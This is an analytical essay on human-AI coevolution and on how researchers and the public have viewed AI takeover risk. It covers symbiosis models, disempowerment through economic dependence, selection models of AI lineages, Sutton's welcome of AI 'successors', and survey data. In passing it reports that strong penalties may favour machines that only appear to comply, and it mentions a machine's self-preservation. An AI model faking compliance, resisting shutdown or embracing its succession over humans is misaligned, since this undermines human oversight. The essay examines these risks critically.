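Olaf Witkowski, who works on artificial life, the study of lifelike systems in software and other media, was answering Stephen Hawking's last writings. Hawking had compared people facing a superintelligent AI to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric project. In 2018 Witkowski, in *Symbiotic AI*, replied that people and machines are already in a symbiosis, by which he meant any close interaction, good or bad. He described three kinds:

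- In mutualism both sides gain, as when a clownfish and a sea anemone protect each other.
- In commensalism one side gains and the other is unaffected. The remora fish eats a shark's scraps, and the shark arguably gets nothing.
- In parasitism one side gains at the other's expense, as a tick does from a deer.

Witkowski accepted that AI could become the parasite and that humans might die off. He also disagreed with LeCun about self-preservation, and used Russell's coffee robot to explain why. Since he doubted that an off switch would stay within reach, he put his hopes in "communication, not control".

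He gave two reasons why people would not end up like the ants. People can reason, so a machine could explain itself to them, and they live in closer contact with AI than ants do with humans. He expected autonomy to rise gradually. Older, less independent systems would survive alongside the newest ones and help people and the most advanced machines keep understanding each other. He also asked whether someone who suddenly became much richer than an old friend would start abusing that friend.

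Most people wouldn't, but that is because they are fond of their friends, and Witkowski has to assume that machines would have a similar fondness. He admitted that his optimism depends on machines that share a means of communication with people, value a kind of wisdom and remain highly cooperative. Assuming that they remain cooperative is close to assuming the conclusion he wanted to reach. Language models do share a means of communication with people, but a machine that learned from scratch might not.

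One of his examples is the mitochondrion, a part of our cells that was once a separate organism. He pointed out that neither partner killed the other. The partnership has lasted more than a billion years, but the mitochondrion has lost most of its genes and can no longer live outside the cell. People might survive a similar union with machines and still have no say in what happens to them.

| Author | Each side changes the other | Both benefit | Humans remain in charge |
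| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Butler, 1863 | yes | yes, while machines need people | no |
| Licklider | yes, as working partners | yes | for a while |
| Engelbart | yes | yes, if people guide the process | yes |
| Sutton | yes | yes, with the right institutions | no |
| Witkowski | yes | probably | not over autonomous AI |

Of the five, only Engelbart holds all three claims, and he was writing about tools.

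### Two populations: an illustration

A simple model can show how the same kind of interaction leads to very different results. The numbers are invented. Suppose that the human population would settle at 100 without machines, and the machine population at *K* without humans. Each unit of one population raises or lowers the level at which the other settles:

humans = 100 + a × machines

machines = K + b × humans

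Each population grows when it is below its level, shrinks when it is above it, and stops at zero.

| Case | a | b | K | Humans end at | Machines end at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each helps the other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Machines gain, people are unaffected | 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Machines gain, people lose | −0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 120 |
| Machines gain, people lose more | −1.2 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
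| The same, but machines can't survive alone | −1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 63 | 31 |
| Each helps, but machines are far more numerous | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 211 | 1,105 |

In the first case, 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 200 for both sides. People lose in both the third and fourth cases, but in the fourth the harm is large enough to eliminate them. The machines then end up at 100 instead of 120 because they lose people's help, but they can survive without it. In the fifth case, the machines can't survive without people, so a smaller human population supports fewer machines. People therefore survive the same amount of harm per machine as in the fourth.

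In the last case both sides benefit, and the human population more than doubles. But people make up only 16% of the total, compared with half in the first case. "Mutual gain" could therefore be an accurate description even while humans were losing control.

We can't tell from the model which row we are in. The model also keeps *a*, *b* and *K* fixed, whereas people and machines that co-evolved would keep changing them.

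### What people and AI systems already do to each other

The first claim has the most evidence. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) focuses on recommenders, programs that suggest videos, products or routes. A recommender is trained on people's choices, and its suggestions influence the later choices used to train its next version.

Such a loop can go wrong without any machine pursuing power. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation in which a program sent police each day to the districts where it predicted the most crime. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one starts with 11 reports and the other with 10. The police go to the first, find crime there and report it, so the program sends them back and gets no new data from the second. In the simulation, the predicted pattern of crime became unrealistic. The researchers corrected this by making the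 program less likely to send police back to a district as crimes the police discovered there were added to the data. People can adjust such a loop once they know it exists.

Other studies that Pedreschi and colleagues cite found that Twitter's personalised timeline amplified political messages, with mainstream right-wing parties gaining more than left-wing ones, and that navigation apps may lengthen journeys once enough drivers use them. In both cases the effect ran mostly from machine to people. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that researchers usually have data on what users chose, but not on what the program had suggested or how often the company retrained it. Researchers would need all three, over many rounds, to show that people and machines change each other. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) adds that results are often contradictory, partly because studies use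 different data and methods. It also notes that it is hard to stop users in the test group from influencing those in the comparison group.

*Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) compared stories that people and a language model wrote by taking turns with stories written by two language models. In the mixed pairs, the model did most of the adjusting to its partner's emotional tone, and the two sides converged little. People explored a wider range of ideas and added more of the new material that changed where the story went. Pairs of models did much less of this. The experiment supports Licklider's view that people and computers contribute different things, at least for writing stories. But it covers only adjustment within a conversation, and a model changes more when a company retrains it.

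AlphaGo Zero is a difficult case for the view that co-evolution is unavoidable. Human players have since learned from its games, but once its designers set it up, people did nothing to change its play. If David Silver's company succeeds in building a machine that learns without human data, that machine could also influence people without being influenced by them.

### Unequal speed

Hawking feared that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete with machines. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, estimate that roughly 25 to 120 AI generations pass for each human one. They count each cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year, as an AI generation.

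Witkowski replied that people change not only through their genes but also by acquiring clothes, devices, knowledge and institutions, and that they may one day edit their genes as well. He claimed only that nobody should assume these changes would be too slow. His view has some support in nature. Bacteria evolve far faster than people do, but people have survived them because the immune system adapts within days and medicine within years.

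But human adaptation can come too late, just as medicine has often arrived after the epidemic. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Advancing on the Co-Evolution Frontier*, which is sympathetic to co-evolution, concedes that the human side generally adapts much more slowly than the tools, and warns that the gap could leave people less capable than before. The institutions that would have to restrain machines, such as laws and courts, are among the slowest to change. A parliament may need years to regulate a model that a person can learn to use in an afternoon. The difference in speed also makes the first claim less reassuring, because a machine that changes a hundred times while people change once is mostly adapting to its own earlier versions and to other machines.

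### When one side stops needing the other

Lo and Zhao, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modelled natural selection among lineages of AI to test Butler's idea that dependence makes machines kind. The copies in a lineage share software and equipment, so they can all fail together. Each copy either spends some of its resources helping people or spends them all on making more copies. After a failure, people can restore the copies they prefer.

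Helping slows a lineage down in normal times, but it works like insurance. Growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, so a lineage that falls to zero once has lost everything it ever gained. The lineages that grow fastest in the long run may therefore help people some of the time. If people restore only the helpful copies and offer no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

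share = p / c − (1 − p) × (self-repair / human repair)

as long as the result is between 0 and 1. Here *p* is the chance of a general failure in each cycle, *c* is the fraction of resources that helping costs, and the last term compares how well the machines can restore themselves with how well people can restore them. Take *p* as 2% and *c* as 10%. Machines that can't repair themselves at all should help

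0.02 / 0.10 = 20%

of the time. If they have a tenth of the human capacity for repair, this falls to about 10%. At roughly a fifth, it reaches zero, even though people could still do the job five times as well. People also have to be good judges. With the same figures and no self-repair, selection favours no help at all unless they tell helpful copies from selfish ones more than about 86% of the time.

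Butler was therefore right only under conditions that could easily disappear. As machines multiply, each may receive less human repair. Checking on machines takes effort from the people who do it but benefits everyone, so people may stop doing it. Even if machines give people some help, it may not be enough for people to survive. Two simulated histories had identical settings apart from the timing of chance failures. In one, the machines had five failures during the first human generation, and people flourished. In the other, the machines had only one failure in that period and multiplied before they had much reason to help, and the human population fell toward zero.

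These results come from a model that assumes selfish machines harm people. The model also leaves to natural selection much of what companies now do on purpose. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the friendly ones, and they might do the same with AI, which would be Butler's mechanism working in our favour. But breeders can select only for traits they notice. Lo and Zhao also allow for deliberate control, and find that when people judge imperfectly, very strong penalties can favour machines that only appear to comply.

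Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the argument about dependence to whole societies. They say economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without them. Workers can strike, consumers have wages to spend and states need taxpayers. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed near 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, most income will no longer go to workers, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens. No machine has to plan this or disobey anyone, because companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't.

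In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment (the last row of the table above), people stay comfortable or get richer but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities, because machines can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues write that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. A machine that follows its owner's instructions can still put the owner's employees out of work, and the owner may have no choice about using it.

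*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They do, though so far it has been safer to assume that progress will continue than that it will stop. A stronger objection is that societies don't abandon everyone whose labour they can do without. Pensioners still vote, and Norway has remained a democracy although oil pays for much of what its government does. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to run the country. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that could replace its soldiers and officials as well as its taxpayers, and no such state has ever existed. Norway's example does suggest that it matters which institutions a state has before it stops depending on its citizens.

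Sutton might answer that this is why people should work on those institutions now. Lo and Zhao would agree about the timing, because they think people should set up good ways to evaluate machines and reward the helpful ones while humans can still influence how AI evolves. But they treat control as useful though unreliable, whereas Sutton thinks it is the wrong goal.

### Successors

In 2015 Sutton divided the history of life into an age of replicators, when things that copy themselves are most prominent, and an age of design, when designed things are most prominent. By 2023 he was suggesting that AIs might eventually assert their place as our "successors", which he saw as an opportunity. In *The future of AI* he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and wants people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

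Succession differs from the partnership of the clownfish and the anemone because a successor replaces what came before, while partners can coexist indefinitely. Someone who accepts Sutton's argument for cooperation need not accept succession, and someone who looks forward to succession has abandoned the third claim and possibly the second.

A defender could compare the successors to children. Parents expect their children to replace them, and most would be sorry if that didn't happen. But parents die anyway, and their children don't usually need to remove them. Parents also have some idea of what they are passing on. A machine that learned from human writing would at least inherit our books and arguments, but one that learned from scratch might inherit only a reward, and perhaps one that didn't match what its designers meant.

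Sutton's case also relies heavily on the word "inevitable", though his own 2015 forecast left some chance that human-level AI would never come. Even if such machines are certain to come, people can still affect when they arrive, what they pursue and how much power they get. Rifat reports agreement in Toronto that history has had unforeseen downturns, and that culture and individual decisions can therefore make a difference.

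## What the press, the public and researchers said, from the 1940s to 2026

Before the 1970s, hardly anyone tried to measure how many people feared learning machines, which is a separate question from whether the fear was justified. The evidence from those years is mainly newspaper cuttings, films and the writings of intellectuals.

In 1949 the editor of The New York Times asked Norbert Wiener to write about the coming machine age. According to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old warnings about new technology, the editor rejected two drafts and asked Wiener to combine them. Wiener declined, and the paper did not run the piece. Wiener ended the surviving draft by writing that people could be humble and live well with the machines' help, "or we can be arrogant and die".

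Other papers did cover his warnings. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* includes cuttings headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil" and, from 1960, "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat". Readers could therefore find both the warning and Arthur Samuel's side of the argument. But we can't judge from a collection of warnings how common such stories were or whether readers believed them.

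### Automation and the bomb

*Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) connects the decade's unease about machines to automation and nuclear weapons. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. Critics feared that automation would put some people out of work and turn the rest into parts of the machinery, though Hong finds as much optimism as pessimism.

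Nuclear missiles made the fear of losing control more literal. A president had two or three hours to recall bombers after sending them, but only minutes to decide whether to fire missiles, which could not be called back. The strategist Herman Kahn thought a nuclear war was most likely to start by accident. In the novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), a burnt-out condenser leads to the bombing of Moscow. In Pomona, California, test launches of missiles made automatic garage doors fly open, and residents wondered whether opening their garages might launch a missile.

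None of these machines learned anything or had a goal. They frightened people because they were fast, complicated and connected to bombs. The computer in the 1970 film *Colossus*, which takes over the world, is much closer to the machine Turing had forecast. Much of the 1960s fear of technology "out of control" was therefore different from the fear Wiener and Samuel were arguing about, although Wiener's example of a machine that decides when to start a nuclear war involves both.

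Hong also writes that people saw artificial intelligence as more threatening than promising. One of his examples is a 1961 comic poem by Felicia Lamport, in which scientists fear that thinking machines will "make mincemeat of Wieners". The pun shows that Lamport expected readers to have heard of Wiener, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed with him.

In 1960 Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation wrote the paper *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* to improve the climate for research on machine intelligence.

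A 1972 poll covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near artificial intelligence. Among those who answered a question about an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes a brief account of the poll by the British AI researcher Donald Michie.

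### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016) studied the press of later decades more systematically. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, they searched more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was, and marked any hopes or fears from a list.

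Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one, but the share of articles that mentioned losing control of the machines more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Total coverage of AI also rose sharply after 2009.

The increase in fear is less certain than it sounds. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years of coverage, and a paragraph counted if just one of the three marked it. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the paragraphs counted did not express that fear. They did find a similar rise on Reddit between 2010 and 2015. Newspapers also report what famous people say, so some of the later increase may reflect the warnings by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking more than any change in readers' views.

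Fast and Horvitz tried to look further back using the newspaper's short summaries of articles from 1956 to 1986. Only 40 summaries mentioned AI, the first in 1977. Earlier articles may still have discussed thinking machines, because a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss an article about electronic brains.

### What the experts expected

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of specialists about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of the 549 people they approached, 170 replied. The median estimate was a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040. Respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The often repeated claim that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad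 outcome comes from adding these two figures.

The answers depended heavily on the group:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 13% | 8% |

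People who had attended conferences on general AI supplied 42% of the replies and were the most worried about catastrophe. The most-cited authors gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of 21%, which is well below one in three but still a large risk.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. He called the questionnaire biased and any talk of imminent superintelligence misguided. If many other sceptics also refused, the survey would make experts seem to expect such machines sooner than they did. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to represent all 379 of them.

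Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to Bostrom's use of these results and organised a survey of his own in March 2016. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. The survey went to 193 fellows of the main American AI association, and 80 replied. It asked one question, when "we will achieve Superintelligence":

- In the next 10 years: 0%
- In 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- In more than 25 years: 67.5%
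- Never: 25%

Etzioni argued that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon, and published the results in an article titled "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone in his survey about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni counted this as evidence that he wasn't worried. They noted that the same figures could have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but still thought the survey had contributed useful data.

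Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point. You can tell very little about whether someone fears machines that match people from when they expect them. Richard Sutton thinks such machines may well come soon and looks forward to them. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) expected them later than most AI scientists did, but still called for more research on the risks, arguing that making the machines safe would itself take decades.

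### The largest surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about both when they expect advances in AI and how dangerous those advances might be. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025, reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The researchers answered in October 2023, so their forecasts predate most of the systems that now write code at the big laboratories.

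The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of machines better than people at every task would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Earlier surveys in the series, in 2016 and 2022, had the same median. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey of 296 researchers conducted in 2019, found a median of 2%.

It is tempting to set this 5% beside Müller and Bostrom's 18% and conclude that experts had calmed down. But 18% is a mean, and a few very high answers can raise a mean a lot while leaving the median where it was. The mean in 2023 was 9%. Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, who are the group most like Grace's, had a mean of 8%, so opinion among technical researchers may have changed little in ten years. (It did not stay flat throughout, since the mean in 2022 was 14%.)

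In 2023, 68% of the same people thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad one at 5% or more.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers about Russell's version of Wiener's warning, that a machine may carry out a request literally and miss its purpose. Fifty-four percent of respondents considered this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. They were also asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, taking actions to gain power. Many researchers seem to have accepted Wiener's point about orders more readily than Omohundro's about power.

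### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues gave different respondents different versions of some questions, and the results are a good reason not to rely on any single number. They asked when machines would outperform people at every task, and separately when machines could take over every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks.

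The answers about extinction were also slightly inconsistent. One group estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 47% of them put it at 10% or more. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI, and 51% of them put it at 10% or more, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely. The difference could be due to chance, or naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine.

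The format of the answer can matter far more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites a 2023 survey on the odds of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered with "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Most people have no settled opinion about numbers like these, so they form one when asked, and the form of the question influences their answer.

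Then there are the people who don't answer. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) noted that only 15% of those approached had responded, and suspected that researchers who weren't worried had ignored the invitation. In the survey, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If nobody else agreed with them, the share among everyone approached would be only

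0.15 × 38% ≈ 6%

If everybody else agreed, it would be 91%. Neither is plausible. But suppose that the people who didn't respond were half as likely to hold this view. The true share would then be

0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 19% ≈ 22%

Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes some kinds of large bias less likely. But within each group, worried researchers may still have been more likely to reply. Grace defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, partly by comparing the survey with one that was 53% larger but had a 4% response rate.

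*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows an extreme case of self-selection. Before a talk on the subject at Harvard, attendees answered a question adapted from Grace's, and their median estimate was around 50%, compared with the researchers' median of 5%.

Even a perfect survey would only report opinions, and Grace and colleagues say that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. Their comparison with other studies partly supports this. In one of those studies, AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while people with a strong record of forecasting other events gave 0.38%. Success in forecasting other events may not make someone better at forecasting an unprecedented one, and nobody yet knows which group was closer to the truth.

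### What the public thinks

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults conducted in late September 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

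Other pollsters get similar totals. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% said "too quickly". Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Only 19% said the pace was about right, compared with 27% in the AP-NORC poll. Undecided people apparently tend to choose the middle answer when they can't choose "not sure".

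The party figures vary more between polls. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a gap of 22 points. A few months earlier, YouGov (2026) had found a gap of only five points, 71% to 66%. Opinion may have split along party lines as the midterm elections approached, or the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of Republicans.

These answers are weak evidence of fear of a machine revolt. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, electricity bills or fake videos, and about as many people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control. People can also want humans in charge of a machine without expecting it to rebel. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is close to nil, would presumably support human control as readily as Russell. A 2015 British poll that Fast and Horvitz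 cite asked a more direct question, and one person in three believed the rise of AI was a threat to humanity.

Still, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the risk of AI escaping human control, "once the stuff of science fiction", as a more pressing concern. General unease is high but has risen only slowly recently. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) polled 3,488 adults and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 50% a year before, while 9% were more excited than concerned.

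### Did the warnings come from outside the field?

People on each side have attributed the other side's views to its motives. One common claim is that those who warn about AI don't work on it. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) noted that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted Etzioni, an AI researcher, who said it was a mistake to confuse intelligence with autonomy.

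There is some truth in this. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the two groups they class as theoretical gave catastrophe a much higher probability than the technical groups did. Vold and Harris note in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021) that academics wrote little about the danger for many years after Turing raised it. The warnings that reached most people in 2014 came from a businessman, a physicist and a philosopher.

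But the idea did not start with them. Dafoe and Russell name Turing, Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, among those who had pointed to the risks. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answers the Marginal Revolution post with a list of leading researchers who had done so. Such lists show that some insiders were worried, but the surveys are better evidence of how common the worry was. Specialists were divided in 1972 and again in 2023. Whatever share of the non-respondents were worried, the worry was never confined to people who knew nothing about computers.

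### Did researchers play the danger down?

The opposite charge is that AI researchers dismissed the risk to protect their work, and they certainly had interests to protect. Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers, when he told the public that a machine was not a genie. Armer said he hoped to make life easier for people in the field. Fast and Horvitz, one of whom worked at Microsoft, wrote that public concern mattered partly because it could lead to regulation "with potentially serious repercussions".

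Russell found a more suspicious example in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a 2016 report by a panel of AI experts, which said that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes Russell's surprise that AI researchers themselves were claiming that superhuman AI is impossible. It does look odd for researchers to say that their field's oldest ambition can't be achieved just as the public starts to worry about it. But the report's sentence begins "Unlike in the movies", and the panel may only have meant to make fun of the films.

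Samuel's job at IBM gave him an interest in defending his view, but that doesn't prove he defended it for that reason. He left the company in 1966 and was still defending the same view in the 1980s, when IBM's sales were no longer his concern. The field as a whole also discussed the risks. In 2009 The New York Times reported that a group of computer scientists was debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

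Some dismissals probably come from unfamiliarity with the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. They may have rejected the film version of the argument because it was the only one they knew. Researchers also tend to think the public is misinformed. In Grace's 2023 survey, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.

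People who warn about AI have interests too. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* asks how anyone can trust people who make their living by investing in AI or by protecting the rest of us from it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar criticism of AI Impacts. Some of its funding is linked to effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on preventing AI disasters, and critics thought its survey questions steered people towards the worst outcomes. The funding is a reason to read the questions carefully, but they are public, and anyone who thinks they are slanted can ask better ones, as Etzioni tried to do.

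The heads of some AI companies now call for a slowdown, according to Ortutay and Sanders. That appears to go against their interest, unless they expect any resulting rules to hurt their competitors more. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google is also hard to interpret. It suggests that the job had constrained him, but by then he had also changed his mind about how soon machines would overtake people.
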